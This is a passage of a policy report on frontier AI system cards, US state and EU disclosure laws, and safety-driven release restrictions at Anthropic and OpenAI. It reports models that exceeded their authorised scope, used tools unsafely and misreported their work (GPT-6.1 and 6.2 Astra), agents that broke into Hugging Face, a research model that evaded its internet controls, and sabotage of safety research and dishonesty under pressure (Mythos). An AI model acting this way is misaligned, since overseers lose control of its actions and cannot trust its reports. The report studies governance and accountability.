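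Integrity, which covers how testers were selected and paid, had the lowest average score, 0.15, and 17 of the 20 reports contained nothing on it. The item suits outside audits better than a developer's own tests, where no auditor is selected, but a developer's staff also have an interest in the result. The scores measure only how thoroughly a report describes these matters, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying that choice.

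### Whether cards improved in 2026

The leading developers' system cards became more detailed in some respects in 2026, but outsiders still can't check many of the claims. Researchers used different measures in 2026 than in 2025, so comparing their scores for the two years doesn't show a trend.

More material is available. Free Systems' *Model Cards* covers 28 models from nine developers and lists OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Anthropic also widened its testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological but not chemical risks. Chemistry experts took part in the tests of Mythos 5.1.

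Long documents can still be hard to check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and could directly verify only about 13 of them (21%). The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete test procedures and a lack of access to what the developer had used. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and a different rubric might give another figure. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Norwegian researchers at Simula also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because these depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings not available to the public.

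Simula compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic provided more information than the other two companies about rival models and about contamination (when test questions get into a model's training data). But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated data. It also reported worrying results under a reassuring headline, where a hurried reader could easily have missed them. In tests by the UK institute, for example, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic was more direct in the executive summary for Mythos 5.1, where it wrote that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

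Disclosure is weaker outside the leading developers' main products. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines cards for models that anyone can download. Their safety sections often rely on broad warnings and don't specify how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* counts 13 AI agents with frontier levels of autonomy. Developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

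Comparing a developer's cards over time is also risky. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because the company changes its datasets and graders. In Anthropic's September card, the ranking of two models depends on the version of VCT used. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version, 0.59 to 0.56, but lower on the updated one, 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic disclosed the change and considers the differences too small to matter.

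The evidence a system card needs to provide has also changed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* explains that, within months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from denying that their models had dangerous capabilities to accepting that their strongest models might have them in biology. The case for release then depends mainly on whether filters stop attackers and security prevents theft. STREAM's first version covers only capability benchmarks, so a card could meet every criterion and still give little evidence about filters or security.

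### How far the reasons for withholding go

Developers have good reasons to withhold some material. A biology question may name a dangerous pathogen, and a transcript may contain steps that an attacker could use. But Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already published a biology question with the most sensitive parts removed. Other details of a test carry little risk. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* discloses that OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for the tests, which helps readers interpret the scores and is of almost no use to an attacker.

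Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding elicitation methods. A scaffold that doubles a model's performance is valuable to competitors, and possibly to attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest giving the full details to an independent party, who can publicly confirm that the testing was sound. The developer could still publish the number of attempts and the size of its elicitation allowance. Secrecy is easier to defend for tests of automated research, where even the indicator level might reveal how much a company's own models speed up its work.

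Developers have a reason to keep test questions private, since published questions can contaminate the training data of later models, but publishing one example carries much less risk than publishing the whole test. Developers could conceivably keep an indicator level secret for the same reason, since a future model might learn from its training data what score to stay below. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. But Anthropic already publishes levels such as the 0.80 for its virology tasks, so it evidently considers the risk of publishing them acceptable.

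Despite these reasons, a developer can generally state its threshold and the reasoning behind it while withholding the test questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places thresholds in its fullest category of disclosure, along with methods and test transcripts. That makes sense for a complete internal report, but a developer can publish a threshold without the methods or transcripts.

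Some developers may leave out a level because they never set one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Developers may also want to judge all the evidence together rather than commit to a number. Reed and colleagues think this can be justified, but want developers to publish in advance the kind of evidence that would suggest a substantially higher risk. Developers could still change their minds if they explained why.

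### The fields a reader needs

New formats can make gaps easier to find. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for example, proposes a permissive standard that draws on existing reports. But no format can supply reasons that a developer never published. To reconstruct a decision, a reader needs these fields in the card:

- The release that the card covers, including who gets access and which abilities the developer has blocked.
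- The snapshot behind each score, the safeguards active during the test, and any later changes to the model.
- The entries that let a reader repeat the threshold finding, from the threat and the dated indicator level to the score, its uncertainty and the elicitation allowance.
- A comparison with human experts or an earlier model on the same version of the test.
- The threshold finding, the evidence that carried most weight, and any disagreement about what it meant.
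- The result that would have led to a different finding.
- The safeguards that the finding required, and those the developer would have used anyway.
- The evidence that the safeguards work, and the residual risk the developer accepted.
- The advice that decision-makers received, the person or body that approved the release, any conditions, and the reasons for departing from the advice.
- The dates of the last important test, the finding, the approval and the release, so that a reader can see whether there was time to act on the results.
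- The outside testers' access, time and payment, and any power the developer had over what they published.
- Each omission, with the reason for it and the name of any independent party that saw the missing material.
- A dated list of corrections to the card, with any effect on the original decision.

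## Records that the law requires developers to write, keep or hand over

Developers must by law disclose some information about their release decisions, but the public rarely learns why they released a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of their tests. The EU's code of practice also calls for developers to give their reasons to a regulator. Developers must keep other records in case an authority or auditor asks for them.

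### Which developers and risks the state laws cover

California acted first. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) dates the Illinois law, SB 315, to 6 July 2026. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts in Illinois from 1 January 2027, and publish a safety framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028.

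The three laws follow the same template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

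This definition limits the argument from marginal risk. A developer may disregard the risk from information only if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. For example, the developer can disregard information that an attacker could find in a textbook, but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot.

The main records, with their deadlines and retention periods, are these:

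| Record | Law | Who receives it | Deadline | How long the developer must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Redacted parts for 5 years |
| Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | Public | At or before deployment | Redacted parts for 5 years |
| Summary of risk from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | State agency | Every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | No period given |
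| Incident report | California, New York, Illinois | State authorities | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two | No period given |
| Audit report | Illinois | Public and state authorities, with redactions | 30 days after the developer receives it | Period of deployment plus 5 years |
| Model Report | EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market | Supporting documentation for 10 years |

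California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a researcher who finds a system card incomplete can complain but can't take the developer to court under these provisions.

### What developers have to publish

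The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and security. One topic is how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" this review, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a detailed description of how the developer handles it. In all three states the framework describes a general procedure, so it doesn't show what happened with any particular model.

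The transparency report does concern a particular model, and must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. A system card can serve as this report. The developer of the invented model could probably meet the requirement for results by writing that the model solved 12 of 40 network tasks and that the developer could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The developer would not have to explain why it closed accounts after one blocked request, or what it would have done if the model had scored lower.

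The requirement to summarise "other steps" could bring more about the release decision into the report. If a developer promises in its framework that a safety group will advise on every release, the group's review is a step taken to fulfil the framework, and the report should mention it. What the public learns about the decision therefore depends partly on what the developer promised.

The states require a developer to publish its reasons only when it materially changes its framework, and the justification must accompany the new version. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders couldn't easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation. The rule should help with that, although it sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

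Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that falsely claimed to have added a filter because of a test result could therefore face a penalty. The ban makes published reasons more trustworthy, but it also gives developers a motive to leave reasons out, since giving none would usually be safer.

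In Illinois the summaries must also be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare developers' claims.

### What goes to a state authority

Under these laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. This includes releasing it to a few vetted customers, but not use by the developer's own staff or giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation. A developer could therefore use a model internally for months before any transparency report is due.

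To cover this period, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, which in New York and Illinois, but not California, the agency has to agree to. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. They don't have to include the decision that followed the assessment, so an official could learn that a developer judged the risk to be low without learning who approved the internal use or on what conditions.

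Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A worrying test result generally doesn't count as an incident, because most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If it happened in such a test, the developer could wait until release and summarise the result in the transparency report.

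### The EU's Model Report

The EU's code of practice calls directly for the reasoning behind a release. Signing the code is voluntary, but, as Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A signatory's Model Report must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the model's systemic risks (the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models), including the safety margins;
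- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the developer decided to proceed, including whether input from outside evaluators informed the decision.

A good answer to the last item would come close to a decision record. The developer of the invented model would have to explain why it accepted one added attack every 20 years and how it arrived at the rule on closing accounts. But the code does not require the developer to say what it would have done with a different test result, so even a complete Model Report may not show that the result affected the decision.

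The duty continues after release. OpenAI commits to updating a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that raises the risk, and a serious incident. Under such a rule, if somebody published a way to bypass the invented model's filter, the developer would have to reassess the risk and revise its report.

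OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception could matter a lot at a company that releases models often, because customers may keep using the old model long after its successor appears.

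The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from developers and fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

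The public will probably see much less than the Commission does. OpenAI writes that its Model Reports are what Californian law calls transparency reports, but the two kinds of report have different required contents and readers. A system card that satisfies Californian law need not contain the justification that the EU code calls for. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its complete framework for California, but only the public summary of its framework for the EU.

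### What developers must keep

The five-year retention rule in the three states covers only information that a developer redacts from a document it publishes. For example, the safety group's memo might make the filter a condition of releasing the invented model. If the developer quoted the memo in its transparency report and redacted the quotation, it would have to keep the quoted text for five years. If it left the memo out of the report, this rule would not require it to keep the memo.

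SB 53 doesn't itself require developers to write down their reasons for accepting a model's risks, but it does require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. OpenAI promises in its compliance document to write such a justification, so it has a legal duty in California to do so. Neither the law nor OpenAI's document sets a period for keeping the justification.

The EU code goes further and requires signatories to keep detailed documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they followed the code. They don't have to collect these decisions in one file in advance, so a regulator who doesn't know what to ask for may miss something important.

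### Complaints from staff

California and Illinois also protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

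The second ground is useful for release decisions because, unlike Anthropic's voluntary channel, it lets an employee report a danger that is specific and serious enough even if no one has broken the rules.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share complaints and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a complaint accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer need not share it with that person. An objection made this way leaves a record outside the team that approved the release, and the directors can't easily claim later that they weren't told. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

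### Yearly audits in Illinois

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the framework and transparency rules. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of redacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

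The auditor's report must describe whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

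Of the requirements in the three state laws, this audit comes closest to examining the reasoning behind a release. The auditor must check whether the developer complied with its framework. If the developer promises there to get advice from a safety group before each release, the auditor has good grounds to ask for that advice and compare it with the decision. The auditor must also assess internal controls, including how the developer has empowered the senior staff responsible for them, and so could report that executives routinely overruled the safety group. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act doesn't define "internal controls", and a less thorough auditor might check only the organisation chart.

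A badly reasoned release can pass the audit, as it can pass Anthropic's yearly procedural review, because it can still comply with every rule. An auditor might also examine a decision months after customers began using the model, which is soon enough to improve the next decision but too late to prevent harm from this one.

The developer redacts the report, publishes it with a summary, and sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can request access to the report, but the permitted redactions still apply. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from disclosure, so it allows for the possibility that they will obtain one. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed" plus five years. The Act doesn't specify which model, although one audit may cover several.

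Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. California's SB 53 requires developers only to describe their approach to using third parties. The state has since provided for a registry of AI auditors in AB 1405, signed in September 2026. New York's bill originally required third-party audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's financial regulator may still consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the state could add some without passing another law.

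### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a compliance framework separate from their older safety policies. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, and OpenAI says it designed the newer document to meet "baseline legal requirements".

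The separation matters because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that counts, and that document contains less than the Preparedness Framework about how the company reaches a decision:

- OpenAI promises to write a justification and to publish details of its assessments, but doesn't repeat its promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.
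- Employees get no right to request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.
- The group's recommendations inform the justification, but readers who want more detail on governance must turn to an appendix of the older policy.

In the compliance document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The first promise would be hard to enforce because OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level and decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The second is easier to check because an auditor with access could see whether the record exists.

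The voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, may also have legal force. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that description. OpenAI writes that its two documents together describe its practices. An attorney general could argue that both bind the company, while OpenAI could reply that it clearly designated only the other one as its frontier AI framework. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Even if OpenAI is right about the designation, a false public statement about following the Preparedness Framework could still be a misleading statement about how it manages risk.

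Anthropic's position is similar. It promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to send internal criticism to the board and to obtain outside reviews of some Risk Reports. If it hasn't repeated these promises in its compliance framework, breaking them wouldn't clearly violate SB 53.

The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. A company can face a penalty for releasing a model that scores above 50% on a certain test if it committed to withholding any such model, but probably not if it committed only to "consider" withholding it. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. A duty to follow one's own framework is most useful when a regulator can also set a minimum for what the framework must contain, but the three state laws mostly list topics without setting one.

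### Federal pressure and the White House accord

The state duties could shrink if federal law overrides them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and a White House policy framework that calls for federal law to replace state rules on AI development. In April the firm thought the New York and California laws could be prime targets. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

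All three state laws also allow a developer to meet a federal standard on incidents instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the federal reports at the same time as federal authorities get them. Illinois would accept the federal standard only if it also required independent audits comparable to the state's own.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would not meet that condition, because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that dropped its auditor would not break any law unless it had also promised the audit in the framework it published under state law.

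## Results that led to a restricted, delayed or cancelled release

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back or restricted several models, citing safety. If the tests influenced these decisions, each case should show a result, a finding, a decision and an announcement, in that order.

The evidence that a test result led to a restriction is strong if the company had already published a rule requiring the restriction, or if it recorded its reasons at the time. If the company only says afterwards that it acted because of a test, its claim is the only evidence for the link, though the claim may well be true.

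### Claude Opus 4 and its smaller sibling

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had not used before. The most relevant result came from a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, participants with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored about 1.7 times as high as the internet-only group.

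Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with CBRN weapons, although it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It did not find that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it called the new protections precautionary and provisional. They included filters against help with such weapons and stronger security for the model's files. Sonnet 4 stayed at level 2.

The best evidence that the results mattered is that Anthropic tested both models under the same policy and gave the stronger protections only to the higher-scoring one. If it had simply wanted to look careful, it could have covered both. However, Anthropic may have expected, before any testing, that the larger model would need protection. It also had a practical motive, since it said that switching the protections on early would simplify releases and let it learn from running them. The link between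 the finding and the decision is well documented, but an outsider can't tell how much the trial contributed to the finding.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity ability. According to a BBC report carried by KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, the company's reason was that the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs. Anthropic released a version of it to the public several months later.

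Anthropic seems to have gone straight from a result to a decision in this case, without first determining whether the model had crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, and they were not among the four dangers it rated in its August Risk Report. The restriction therefore probably didn't follow from a rule, and an outsider could not have used the policy to predict it or to know when it should end.

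Restricting the release so that defenders get access first suits the danger, because an attacker can exploit a bug as soon as a model finds it, while the software's maintainers need time to repair it. Anthropic also kept cyber restrictions on later models such as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which makes it less likely that the April decision was only a way to attract attention. The later restrictions don't show how good at finding bugs a model has to be before Anthropic withholds it.

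### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI left a much fuller record for GPT-6 Astra. It published its first finding within a day of making it, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), then published two more posts and a system card.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Result | Several days of internal tests indicated significant advances in coding and cybersecurity |
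| Night of 6 August | Finding | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level |
| 7 August | Decision and announcement | It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Further announcement | Its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Decision | It restarted that run under new requirements |
| 1 September | New finding and decision | Astra had reached Critical; OpenAI would limit access to its strongest cyber functions |
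| 3 September | Release | OpenAI published the system card |

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

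According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity, but it could not rule this out. Under the framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only High in cybersecurity, so the Astra finding had an immediate effect on work inside the company.

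One change is especially easy to trace because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the finding, the date and the measure that resulted from it. OpenAI says it already monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools. After the finding of 7 August, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

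The pause in training is weaker evidence that Astra's test results affected OpenAI's decisions. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed its slower pace to both this incident and the early evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as following the incident. Astra played no part in the attack, and OpenAI might have paused training even if Astra had done badly in every cyber test.

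By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence to publish. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

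These results support the finding but don't quite match the threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems. The account of the expert tests covers one browser and one operating system. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post why this was enough, or what result would have left Astra at High. The gap would matter more if OpenAI had used the same evidence to clear the model instead of choosing the stricter level.

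OpenAI then gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported both the restriction and the Critical finding on 1 September, two days before the release.

The company tested safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model acting without authorisation. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

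OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but didn't state a minimum acceptable refusal rate in its post of 1 September. The record therefore contains clearer reasons for strengthening Astra's protection than for judging that protection strong enough. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

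None of OpenAI's three posts mentions a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, names the person who approved the release, or gives an earlier planned release date. Without that date, outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was. The release came only four weeks after the first finding.

The biology results show what a more traceable finding looks like. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company gives an indicator level for each of its four tests for the High threshold:

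| Test | Indicator level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines a question may still know the answer. Astra refused many questions on the third test, and counting those refusals put it above the indicator level. With three of the four scores above their levels, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and kept the corresponding safeguards, which it already had. Readers can follow every step of this decision, but it changed little. The cybersecurity finding had a much larger effect, yet OpenAI gave no comparable levels in the posts announcing it.

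### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

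Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays more of the Journal's account. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. Jain described a trade-off with laziness, the tendency to give up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but a model that keeps trying may also be more likely to go beyond its instructions.

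OpenAI's explanation directly links the result to the decision, but little else is public. The articles contain no scores. Jain's "bar" concerns how the model behaves, so it is not one of the Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds. Jain's statement doesn't establish who made the decision. Because OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra in-house, state law did not require it to publish its test results in a transparency report.

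Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. Associated Press (2026) wrote that the company was "delaying" the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* called the model "scrapped", though OpenAI would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, used the less definite "shelved". Mint's headline described a pause, but its first sentence described scrapped plans.

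GPT-6.1 Astra is best described as a cancelled version, and OpenAI's customers had to wait longer for their next upgrade. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released on 17 November. That was between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October launch. OpenAI's own wording suggests a delay, because on 18 November it gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of "holding back" a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

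If OpenAI had repaired and released GPT-6.1, it would probably have published scores showing what had improved. Because it made a new version instead, outsiders judging the decision can compare GPT-6.2 only with GPT-6, the last model OpenAI released in this line.

It is unclear whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 to the same standard as GPT-6.1. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for the new models, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI could have applied the same standard to both if GPT-6.2 was much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6. Or its decision on GPT-6.1 may have rested mainly on that model's failure to stay within its authorised scope, with poor reporting as a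 lesser concern. Either explanation is consistent with faithful use of the tests, but OpenAI may instead have lowered its standard. GPT-6.1's scores would help to settle this.

In the same month, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around the controls that kept it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training and tool use for its most capable models. The company said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident was not one of the test results behind the cancelled release, although it may have made executives less willing to take risks.

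### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic's case begins with a finding about its own research. On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, the Swedish site Techkoll relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's article, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), doesn't specify which part. It is a weak source because AI wrote it, under human review, from the headline and introduction of the original.

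The report probably refers to the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met. According to Zinner, Anthropic had said in a filing on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. The 10 November statement omitted the sentence about current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

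Because Anthropic based the finding on expectations and its overall rate of progress, no published test result explains the change. METR's reviews appeared on 5 November, between the two filings. Using the unredacted August Risk Report, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. This calculation might have influenced Anthropic, but the dates alone don't show that it did. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations had also leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covered.

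The policy's plans for this threshold are to record Anthropic's critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including the company's own models. They also include more ambitious security research and systematic assessments of the models' alignment. In the filing, however, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to a CNN story carried by Scripps News. It also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

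Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the six-week training delay was proactive and was not a response to a safety or security risk. By his account, then, no alarming test result prompted it. The company would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models against theft.

The reason for pausing general release is less clear. CNN's account doesn't link the pause to the threshold Anthropic had met three weeks earlier, though the policy includes a promise to delay development and deployment in some circumstances. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents Anthropic's actions as first steps towards voluntarily following a law he would like to see. Its principles include mandatory testing, limits on the use of AI to improve itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. The 14-day wait looks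 like an early version of such a limit.

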